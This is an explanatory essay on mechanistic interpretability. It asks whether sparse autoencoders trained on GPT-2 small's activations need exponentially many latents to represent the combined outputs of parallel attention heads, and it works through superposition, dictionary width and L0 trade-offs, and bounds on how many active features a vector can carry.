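# Can sparse autoencoders represent features that combine exponentially across attention heads?

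## Attention heads, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of vectors and describes each activation as a sum of a few entries from that dictionary. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network computes its outputs from its weights and activations. They apply it mostly to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which run in parallel and add their results into one shared vector. One objection, from 2025, is that a dictionary for such a sum would need an entry for every combination of what the heads do, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads. What a dictionary can represent, what it learns in training and what the network computes are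 separate questions.

### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a stored list of numbers for that token and position, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A standard layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

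GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because so many people have studied its internals. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*), or 144 heads in all. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head works internally with 64 (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026).

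The residual stream's 768 coordinates have no special meaning individually. Rotating the whole space would leave the model's behavior exactly the same if every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match. Interpreting the stream therefore requires finding meaningful directions in it, and the architecture does not indicate which directions those are.

### What one head adds

Researchers say, as shorthand, that a head "reads" from the stream at some positions and "writes" to it at another. Here $x_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$. A head computes its output at position $i$ in three steps.

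1. A value map $W_V$, a 64 × 768 matrix, compresses the vector at each position to 64 numbers: $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. The head averages these with attention weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The weights are positive and sum to one, and they cover position $i$ and the positions before it.
3. An output map $W_O$, a 768 × 64 matrix, turns the average back into a vector of the stream's size.

Together:

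$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The formula leaves out bias terms and the layer normalisation that rescales each vector before it enters a head. The attention weights come from two more matrices, which turn $x_i$ into a "query" and each $x_j$ into a "key". The dot product of query and key, which GPT-2 small divides by 8, gives a score for each pair of positions, and a softmax converts the scores into weights. If a head puts weight 0.9 on the token "Mary" and 0.1 on "store", it multiplies each token's vector by $W_O W_V$ and outputs 0.9 times the "Mary" result plus 0.1 times the "store" result.

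The product $W_O W_V$ has rank at most 64, so each head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. The twelve heads in a layer could in principle write to subspaces that don't overlap, which would just fill the stream, but the architecture doesn't require this. Across the whole model, some overlap is unavoidable because the 144 heads have 9,216 dimensions in total, twelve times as many as the stream.

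Textbooks usually present an attention layer differently. They stack the twelve 64-number results into one list of 768 and multiply it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, gives the same result as a plain sum:

$$y_i = \left[\,W_O^{1}\; \cdots\; W_O^{12}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r_i^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}$$

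The stream then goes from $x_i$ to $x_i + y_i$. The heads' outputs add exactly, but each output is still a nonlinear function of the text, since the attention weights depend on the input through the softmax.

The twelve heads of a layer are also independent in the sense that none has access to another's output before the next layer. But they all read the same stream, and their outputs can be statistically dependent, as in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences that name two people and break off just before the name of the one who receives something. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Three of these, called Name Mover Heads, attend to the right name at the end of the sentence and copy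 it to the output. Two of the three, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9, counting from zero), are in the same layer. They do the same job on the same input, so their outputs vary together.

In layer 10, head 10.0 is the third Name Mover. Head 10.7 attends to names in the same way but writes in the opposite direction, which lowers the model's confidence in the name. The two contributions partly cancel in the layer's output. A dictionary trained on that output receives only the net vector, which doesn't show what each head contributed.

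A head's behaviour is what it does across inputs, so it is a function rather than a direction. Wang and colleagues tested this for the Name Movers by feeding many names through each head's $W_O W_V$ matrix and checking which words the result favoured. The input name was among the top five in over 95 per cent of cases, against under 20 per cent for an average head. The single behaviour "copy the name" therefore yields different vectors for Mary and John, so counting behaviours is different from counting directions. Other behaviours are just as general. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers, lists head 4.11 as a previous-token head and head 5.5 as an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it.

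### Features and superposition

A feature, loosely, is a property that the network itself represents, such as the text being French or the current token being a surname. An exact definition has been hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network might have found before we did. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer this one, though they admit that it is slightly circular. The choice matters here because the first definition counts every combination of features as a feature, which makes the number of features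 exponential by definition.

The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

$$a(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector on input $x$, the number $f_j(x)$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present, and $w_j$ is a fixed direction that belongs to that feature. When several features are present, their vectors add. The properties can be as complicated as one likes, since $f_j$ may be any nonlinear function of the text; only the step from feature values to the vector is linear. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

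The idea that each feature is a single direction with a strength attached remains a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues discuss findings that language models represent days and months as points on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which a single direction cannot capture. Researchers still dispute whether these circles are basic features or arise from several ordinary features packed together.

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. The proposed explanation, superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

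Superposition works when few features are active at once, as an example with three features in a plane shows. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is perfect. With two features active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the right features show up at half their strength. With all three active at strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

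Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. These were toy networks with features the experimenters made up. Researchers don't know the features of a real language model in advance, so they use sparse autoencoders to look for them.

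### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input after passing it through an inner layer. In most autoencoders the inner layer is narrow. Here it is much wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be active at a time. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $a$ into a list of coefficients $z$, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into a vector:

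$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry. If $d_j$ is the $j$-th column, the reconstruction is a fixed offset plus $\sum_j z_j d_j$, a form chosen to match the linear representation hypothesis. A latent is a dictionary entry together with the encoder unit that computes its coefficient $z_j$.

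Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a very large number of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used 8 billion, taken from the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. Researchers usually hold the columns of the decoder to unit length, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its dictionary vectors.

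Such a dictionary has a width, which is the total number of latents, and an L0, which is the number of latents active on one input, usually reported as an average. For example, a dictionary can have a width of 131,072 and an L0 of 128. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512, the number of neurons in their MLP, to 131,072. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, about 171 per dimension of the residual stream, and with up to 16 million on GPT-4. Some latents stop firing during training, so width can overstate how many a dictionary uses. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

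Ideally, training would keep L0 small directly, but L0 is a count that changes in whole-number jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute, but it pushes every active coefficient below its true value. For example, if an activation is exactly $c$ times one dictionary vector, the autoencoder minimises $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum is at $z = c - \lambda/2$.

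Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is fixed at $k$, and it trains on reconstruction error alone. In their tests, TopK reconstructed better than the ReLU baseline at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, regardless of its complexity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by ranking coefficients across a whole batch, so the number of latents can vary between inputs while averaging $k$.

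### Why reconstruction is not enough

With more latents than dimensions, perfect reconstruction is easy and uninformative. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 1,536 latents, one for each of the 768 coordinate axes and one for each opposite direction, reconstructs every possible activation exactly. Any rotation of this dictionary does too. There are infinitely many rotations, so the reconstruction term alone is not enough to select one.

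Sparsity gives a way to choose between dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well. A dictionary of axes needs hundreds of latents for a typical activation. If the network's activations really are sums of a few features, a dictionary that contains those features needs only a few. Bricken and colleagues point out that sparsity also makes it possible to find the coefficients. Even with the right dictionary, working out thousands of coefficients from a few hundred numbers would be impossible in general, and it is possible here only because most of them are zero. Finding them exactly is still computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-pass encoder partly because they were concerned that a stronger solver could recover features that the network itself cannot read.

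But sparsity does not single out the right dictionary either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$, the maximum sparsity, would reconstruct perfectly by placing a latent at every point of the space. Every combination of features would then have its own dictionary entry. Such an autoencoder would be useless, because two activations with a feature in common need not share a latent.

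Where training falls between these extremes is an empirical question, and expectations have dropped. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cited both theory and experiments to support the claim that an L1 penalty can recover the true features underlying a dataset. Three years later, Shi and colleagues report an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers them only under strict conditions on sparsity.

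### Latents and features

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes latents from features. It defines a latent as a function that gives its activation on each input, paired with a direction that it contributes to the reconstruction. It defines a feature as a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. The earlier literature used the terms more loosely, and Bricken and colleagues use "feature" for both. The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, but the number of features is unknown.

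Latents can fail to match the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in a small language model that fires on apostrophes, except those in words like "I'll" and "don't", which other latents cover. The model may represent three kinds of apostrophe, or the dictionary may have split one property into three latents. The list of latents would be the same in either case. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the directions of two latents don't determine whether they fire together. Two latents can share a direction and never fire on the same input, as happens when one feature is divided between them, and two latents with perpendicular directions can always fire together.

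It also doesn't help much that a dictionary's entries seem meaningful. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

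## The objection and the counting behind it

Alex Gibson raised the objection about exponential combinations in a short 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where interpretability researchers often post unfinished ideas. The post opens with its thesis: *Minimizing components used per input ≠ Minimizing number of global components*. The first quantity is the number of parts an explanation needs for one input, and the second is the number it needs for all inputs together. Gibson thinks many methods minimise only the first. His examples are sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis such as tracing Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, and attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations.

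Keeping the left-hand side small lets a researcher give a short explanation of any given input. Gibson objects that there is no reason to expect the network to work that way. It may combine hundreds of features on every input, in which case the short explanation is unfaithful. He adds that researchers can't fix this by making a new feature for each combination, because there are exponentially many combinations.

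He doesn't conclude that networks are impossible to understand. An operating system may use thousands of parts for a single task, but people still understand operating systems because they have few enough parts to learn and every task is some combination of them. The analogy shows that a system can use many parts at once and still be understandable. It doesn't show that a trained network like GPT-2 has such parts, since nobody divided it into pieces in advance, as engineers did with the operating system.

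One commenter disputed the claim that networks needn't be sparse. A layer can carry out more computations, such as logic gates, than it has neurons, but the commenter argued that the known ways of doing this work only if few of those computations receive a non-baseline input at once. Gibson replied that "few" must be quantified. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons (12 layers of 3,072), and he had far fewer components than that in mind. He saw no reason to reject an explanation in which every head in GPT-2 small contributes to an output. He then applied the argument to heads, arguing that if several of them have independent high-level behaviours, a sparse autoencoder won't fix the problem because it would need exponentially many features.

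The reply and the answer don't really conflict. The commenter's limit applies to computations that outnumber the neurons, and a layer has far more neurons than its twelve heads. Features can also be sparse when every head is active. If each of the twelve heads writes one of ten possible vectors, 90 per cent of the possible vectors are absent. Whether a dictionary can represent these features depends on how many entries it needs.

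### Counting parts and combinations

Take a layer with $H$ heads. On each input, each head picks one of its own $K$ output directions and writes it with strength 1. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} d_{h,k_h}$$

where $k_h$ is the choice that head $h$ makes. If the heads choose independently, there are $K^H$ possible outputs. With 12 heads and 10 directions each, that is a trillion.

A dictionary can represent all trillion combinations with $H \times K = 120$ latents, one for each direction of each head. It reconstructs any output by activating the 12 latents that match the heads' current directions, because the decoder adds its active entries just as the layer adds its heads. A space of 768 dimensions has room for 120 linearly independent directions, and the encoder can then recover each coefficient exactly with a linear map. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's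 online series on interpretability, calls this kind of structure "composition as addition". It gives near-orthogonality between features as a sufficient but not strictly necessary condition.

Chris Olah, a co-author of the early papers on superposition, made the same comparison two years before Gibson's post. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which neurons represent coloured shapes. One code has a neuron for every pair of colour and shape, and another has a separate neuron for each colour and each shape. In the second code, the number of features a researcher has to understand grows linearly, while the number of objects those features can describe grows exponentially. Olah considers this critical to any hope of understanding neural networks. Gibson wants much the same thing, a manageable set of parts that combine freely, so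 the disagreement is about whether sparse autoencoders can supply it.

Between one latent per direction and one latent per complete output there are intermediate dictionaries. Divide the heads into blocks of $g$, and give each block a latent for every combination of choices inside it. There are $H/g$ blocks with $K^g$ combinations each, and one latent per block is active at a time:

$$\text{width} = \frac{H}{g}\,K^g, \qquad L_0 = \frac{H}{g}$$

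For 12 heads with 10 directions each, this gives the following sizes.

| Heads covered by one latent ($g$) | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 12 |
| 2 | 600 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 6 | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 |

All six dictionaries reconstruct every output perfectly. The number of latents needed grows exponentially only when L0 is below the number of active heads, and the exponent is the number of heads that each latent has to cover.

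How fast the width grows also depends on what stays fixed as heads are added. Going from 12 heads to 24 while keeping two heads per latent doubles both the width, from 600 to 1,200, and L0, from 6 to 12. Holding L0 at 6 instead requires four heads per latent, which raises the width from 600 to 60,000. So Gibson's exponential growth occurs if L0 must stay fixed, but growth is linear if L0 can increase with the number of heads.

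Could a cleverer dictionary avoid the cost without a higher L0? Not by much. Suppose the $HK$ directions are linearly independent and a dictionary of width $W$ reconstructs every output exactly with at most $s$ active latents. There are at most $(eW/s)^s$ ways to choose the active latents. Any one choice can produce only vectors in an $s$-dimensional flat (a plane, or its equivalent in more or fewer dimensions). If we use the heads' directions as coordinates, every output is a string of zeros and ones, in other words a corner of a cube, and an $s$-dimensional flat contains at most $2^s$ corners of a cube. To cover all the outputs, the dictionary must therefore satisfy

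$$\left(\frac{2eW}{s}\right)^{s} \ge K^H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W \ge \frac{s}{2e}\,K^{H/s}$$

The blocks use $s\,K^{H/s}$ latents, within a factor of about 5.4 of this bound. For example, at an L0 of 2, any dictionary needs at least roughly 370,000 latents, and the blocks use 2 million.

These numbers are for one layer. The residual stream at the end of GPT-2 small contains the outputs of all 144 heads and the MLPs. If every head counted as active, a dictionary of parts would have an L0 of 144 for the heads alone, slightly more than the 128 in the earlier example of a dictionary's size. Reducing that to 36 would take blocks of four heads and 360,000 latents. But many heads may write almost nothing on a typical input, which would lower the L0 needed, so counting heads can't settle whether L0 is too low in practice.

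Training data is also a problem for the bottom row of the table, because a trillion combinations is 125 times the number of activations in Bricken and colleagues' training set. Most combinations would never occur in training, so no latent could specialise in them. A dictionary of parts avoids this problem because it can reconstruct a new combination as long as training included each part.

### Heads that vary in strength and spread their attention

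Real heads don't choose one vector from a list and write it at full strength. Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes combinations less attractive.

A latent has only one coefficient, so a latent for a pair of outputs fixes the ratio of their strengths. Suppose each head can write with strength 1, 2 or 3. A dictionary of parts still needs only 120 latents, because their coefficients can vary separately. A dictionary of pairs needs a separate latent for every ratio, and three strengths give seven ratios. Each pair of heads then needs 700 latents instead of 100, or 4,200 for the whole layer. If the strengths vary continuously, no finite dictionary of pairs is exact at an L0 of 6.

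Attention weights also spread over several tokens, so a head usually writes a blend. For instance, one head might put weights 0.6 and 0.4 on its outputs $a_1$ and $a_2$, while another puts 0.7 and 0.3 on $b_1$ and $b_2$. Parts describe the sum with four latents. Pairs need three:

$$0.6\,(a_1 + b_1) + 0.1\,(a_2 + b_1) + 0.3\,(a_2 + b_2)$$

If $H$ heads each blend $m$ directions, latents that each stand for one direction from one head need $Hm$ active at once. Latents that each stand for one choice by every head need at least $H(m-1)+1$, unless the weights happen to line up. For 12 heads that each blend five directions, this is at least 49 instead of 60, so a dictionary of a trillion combination latents would reduce the number of active latents by less than a fifth.

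There is a well-documented case of heads that blend far more than five things. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, an October 2025 paper with the same author name as the LessWrong post (Gibson), analysed six of the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. These heads spread their attention over a long stretch of preceding text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. The softmax turns scores into weights by dividing by their total. For these heads, the total stays fairly stable across ordinary texts, so Gibson could take it from a single "calibration text" and treat it as a constant.

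Once the totals are constants, each preceding token makes a fixed contribution, scaled by how far back it is. The six heads also attend over similar distances, so Gibson replaced their six distance profiles with one. He could then add each token's six contributions in advance, reducing the group to a single weighted sum over the text. He fixed the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of the context window, and used the sum to look for neurons that respond to the surrounding text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words like "colour", "favour" and "BBC" push it one way, and "color", "favor" and "mom" push it the other.

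The approximation has limits, such as on programming text, where common function words are less frequent and the totals shift. Still, this is good evidence for the LessWrong argument's claim that many heads contribute together, since six heads do so on every input and a short list of active heads would miss that. It is poor evidence that their outputs multiply into independent combinations, because the heads average nearly the same tokens with nearly the same weights, so their outputs rise and fall together. For a fixed current token and position, one vector per vocabulary token describes all six heads, which requires about 50,000 vectors rather than 50,000 to the sixth power.

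An autoencoder could still do poorly on these heads for a reason unrelated to exponentials. The sum may contain hundreds of different tokens, each with a small coefficient, and a dictionary with an L0 of 30 can't represent them all individually. It would have to represent them in groups, perhaps with a latent for British text, which would leave some error.

### A behaviour is not a direction

Gibson's remark about heads refers to "independent high-level behaviours", while the count above is of directions. A name-copying head has one behaviour but writes a different vector for each name, so a dictionary needs a latent for each name it has to distinguish.

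This makes $K$ much larger than the number of behaviours a researcher would attribute to a head. Suppose all twelve heads in a layer could copy any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and every copied token needed its own latent. The twelve heads would then need 600,000 latents, more than four times the width of the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. That is still far fewer than the number of combinations, which is about $10^{56}$. Copying multiplies the number of latents by the number of things to copy, but the total still grows only linearly with the number of heads.

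Heads with several roles don't change this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimates that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small have multiple unrelated roles. Such a head's $K$ is the total of what it can write in each role, so extra roles add latents.

Gibson's argument still has force in one respect, because the list of latents leaves out the rules that produce them. A dictionary might have one latent for "Mary, copied from earlier" and another for "John, copied from earlier", but nothing in it records that a single rule produces both. That rule is in the head's attention pattern and its $W_O W_V$ matrix. Measured by the right-hand side of his inequality, 600,000 latents are a bad description of twelve copying heads, even though they reconstruct the layer with only twelve active at a time. In the operating-system analogy, this would be like documenting a sorting routine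 by listing every sorted list it has returned.

Gibson makes a related point about single neurons in another short post. People often explain a neuron by saying that it measures the degree of some concept, such as how positive a text's sentiment is. He argues that if this explanation were complete, it would still apply after someone stretched or squeezed the neuron's intermediate values while keeping their order and both endpoints. If the network breaks after this change, it must be using something that the explanation omits. Gibson proposes this test but doesn't report running it. The argument also applies to latents, whose labels usually come from the inputs that activate them most.

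### Capacity, training and conjunctions

"You would need exponentially many features" can be a claim about capacity, about training or about what the network computes.

As a claim about capacity, the objection is that no dictionary of manageable size can reconstruct the heads' combined output. This is false for additive outputs if L0 can be as large as the number of active parts. However, the table assumes that the residual stream can keep the parts distinct. This is easy with 120 directions in 768 dimensions, but much less obvious with 600,000, where it depends on how many are active at once.

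The more modest claim about training is that a dictionary of parts may exist, but a penalty on every active latent favours a dictionary further down the table. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, gives a small example. A model represents squares and circles that are red or blue, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the four latents "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle" needs one active latent per object, while "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" need two. The post predicts that an autoencoder with four latents will learn the combinations, which describe the activations well but are not the variables the model uses.

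The example is unusually favourable to combinations because two heads with two outputs each need four latents whether the dictionary represents the parts or the pairs. With ten outputs each, they need 20 latents for the parts and 100 for the pairs. Width therefore limits how far training could go towards representing combinations. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has room for the table's blocks of four heads, which need 30,000 latents, but not for its blocks of six. So the realistic danger is a dictionary that merges a few parts at a time, which the researcher may not notice because its reconstructions would be excellent.

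The remaining possibility is that the network itself computes features for combinations. Olah's example shows why it might. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With a separate neuron for each pair, this is a simple weighted sum. With separate neurons for colours and shapes it is impossible, because any weighted sum $f$ of the parts satisfies

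$$f(\text{black circle}) + f(\text{white triangle}) = f(\text{black triangle}) + f(\text{white circle})$$

The two scores on the left can't both be above a threshold while the two on the right are below it. To make this distinction, a network has to build a conjunction feature with a nonlinear step, and a dictionary for the later activations should then contain that feature.

Heads in the same layer can't jointly build such a feature in that layer's output, because they run in parallel and their outputs are only added together. A single head can respond to a combination that is already in the residual stream, and the MLP after the attention layer can combine what several heads wrote. In the 12-by-10 example, there are 6,600 pairs of outputs from different heads and a trillion twelve-way combinations. But the dictionary needs extra latents only for the conjunctions the network computes, and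 an MLP with 3,072 neurons does not compute a trillion of them separately.

It can be hard to decide whether a combination counts as a feature, even when the vectors are purely additive. Bushnaq, in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, imagines a model that stores a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, where each animal is a weighted sum of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits read the "elephant" direction, and others read the attributes. A dictionary can describe the activation with either animals or attributes, but using all 1,050 directions at their full feature values would count everything twice and overshoot the activation.

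Several commenters replied that such a model has no separate notion of an elephant. They saw "elephant" as an arbitrary combination of the attributes that actually vary, like "red triangle", for which a dictionary should learn "red" and "triangle". An elephant direction would have to vary independently of the attributes, so that the model could distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit of the same description. Bushnaq answered that the example doesn't depend on this, since one could give each animal some random coordinates on top of its attributes. The dispute is about whether a direction counts as a feature because later circuits use it or because it can vary on its own. Even if use is enough, the example has a thousand animals, a tiny fraction of the $2^{50}$ combinations that fifty yes-or-no attributes would allow.

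Addition alone also doesn't record which parts belong together. The sum of "red", "triangle", "blue" and "square" is the same vector whether the triangle is red or blue. A network needs another mechanism to keep track of this, and *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses one in which "ID" vectors mark the items that go together. An ID vector works like a numbered tag and may have no meaning in terms of the input. A researcher who looks only for meaningful directions could discard it as noise, although the network needs it to distinguish a red triangle from a blue one.

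## How many features a vector can carry at once

Twelve copying heads might need 600,000 directions, but the residual stream of GPT-2 small has only 768 dimensions. A vector of this size can still keep a huge number of possible features apart if few of them are active on the same input. The number of features that can be active together is a tighter limit than the number of possible features.

### Representing a feature and reading it

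Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active on any input. Linear representation is the claim that the activation is the sum $a = \sum_j f_j w_j$ of strengths times directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature also has a probe vector $p_i$ whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within a small error:

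$$\lvert \langle p_i, a\rangle - f_i \rvert < \varepsilon$$

This must hold for every input with at most $k$ active features, whatever their strengths between −1 and 1.

The two claims differ because a probe need not point the same way as its feature. They are easy to confuse because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a dot product with the activation. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) still read them perfectly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. For example, cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 add up to (5, 3), and the probes return 2 and 3.

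In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder rows act as probes and the decoder columns as directions. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the features point almost the same way, all the probes point almost the same way, and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature, yet every reading is still accurate. This requires long vectors and can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1. A latent whose encoder and decoder vectors differ is therefore not necessarily badly trained.

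### Why the number of active features matters so much

A reading contains the feature's own strength plus a contribution from every other active feature:

$$\langle p_i, a\rangle = f_i\,\langle p_i, w_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,\langle p_i, w_j\rangle$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It stays below $\varepsilon$ with $k$ active features if every overlap $\langle p_i, w_j\rangle$ is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Garg and colleagues find suitable vectors by choosing them at random. Each coordinate is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, with equal probability, and each feature's direction also serves as its probe. Two such vectors overlap by more than $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so a set in which every pair passes exists once $d$ exceeds $4\ln m/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives

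$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm in this formula, it can grow exponentially with $d$. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of features the space can hold. But keeping twice as many features active at once takes four times as many dimensions.

No other arrangement can do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs $d$ to be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Their proof puts all the overlaps into an $m \times m$ matrix, with one row per probe and one column per feature. Since all the vectors live in $d$ dimensions, the matrix has rank at most $d$, and accurate readings require its diagonal entries to be close to 1. A theorem that Alon published in 2003 implies that such a matrix must have a high rank if all its other entries are tiny. So if $d$ is too small, every group of about $m/4k$ features contains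 a pair that overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are then enough of these pairs that at least one probe overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with $2k$ different features. At least $k$ of those features push the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly $k$ of these makes the reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

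A decoder that considers all the features jointly can do better. Results from the mid-2000s in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that $d$ of order $k\log(m/k)$ suffices for suitable directions. One method finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation exactly. A sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoder doesn't search like this, and Garg and colleagues show that its bias and ReLU lower the requirement by at most a constant factor, because if they can separate "on" from "off", a threshold on the plain reading can too.

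The lower bound is about getting every input right, so it doesn't contradict the example of three features in a plane, where a ReLU removed the false readings completely. A ReLU can greatly reduce the average error and still fail on some inputs. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two features pointing in opposite directions along a line. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently, a ReLU decoder recovers 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half. But when both features are active at equal strength, they cancel, as the three in the plane did.

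### What this means for GPT-2 small

If each head has one active feature, $k = 12$ for a layer and $k = 144$ for the whole model. The table puts these values into the formulas with 600,000 possible features and natural logarithms, leaving out all constants.

| Active features | $k^2$ | Joint decoding suffices: $k\ln(m/k)$ | Linear reading needs: $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$ | Linear reading suffices: $k^2\ln m$ |
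|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 130 | 630 | 1,900 |
| 144 | 20,736 | 1,200 | 35,000 | 276,000 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable with 768. Garg and colleagues leave the constant in their lower bound unspecified, so the true requirement for 12 features could be well below or well above 630. Their main proof also applies only when $m$ is larger than $5k^3/\varepsilon^2$. If readings may be off by up to one half, this threshold is about 35,000 features for $k = 12$ but 60 million for $k = 144$, so the 35,000 dimensions in the second row are an extrapolation.

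The random construction does have an explicit constant. With the same tolerance, it guarantees accurate readings of 12 active features in about 31,000 dimensions, but only one in 768 dimensions. The guarantee covers the worst possible input, which may never occur in text.

None of this is a problem when the features fit without overlapping, as the 120 directions in the earlier example can.

At the other extreme, if only one feature is active at a time, a trillion directions fit into about 440 dimensions by the same formula. Under that condition, GPT-2 small's residual stream has room for a separate direction for every combination of what twelve heads write. But adding the heads' outputs doesn't spread the directions out that way. If the parts are perpendicular and of equal length, two sums that share eleven of their twelve parts have a cosine of 11/12, so they point in nearly the same direction.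 The network would need a nonlinear step to give each combination its own well-separated direction.

### Typical inputs

The $k^2$ comes from allowing for the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. On a typical input, much of it cancels. If the signs are random, the combined interference from 12 features is about $\sqrt{12}$ times the interference from one.

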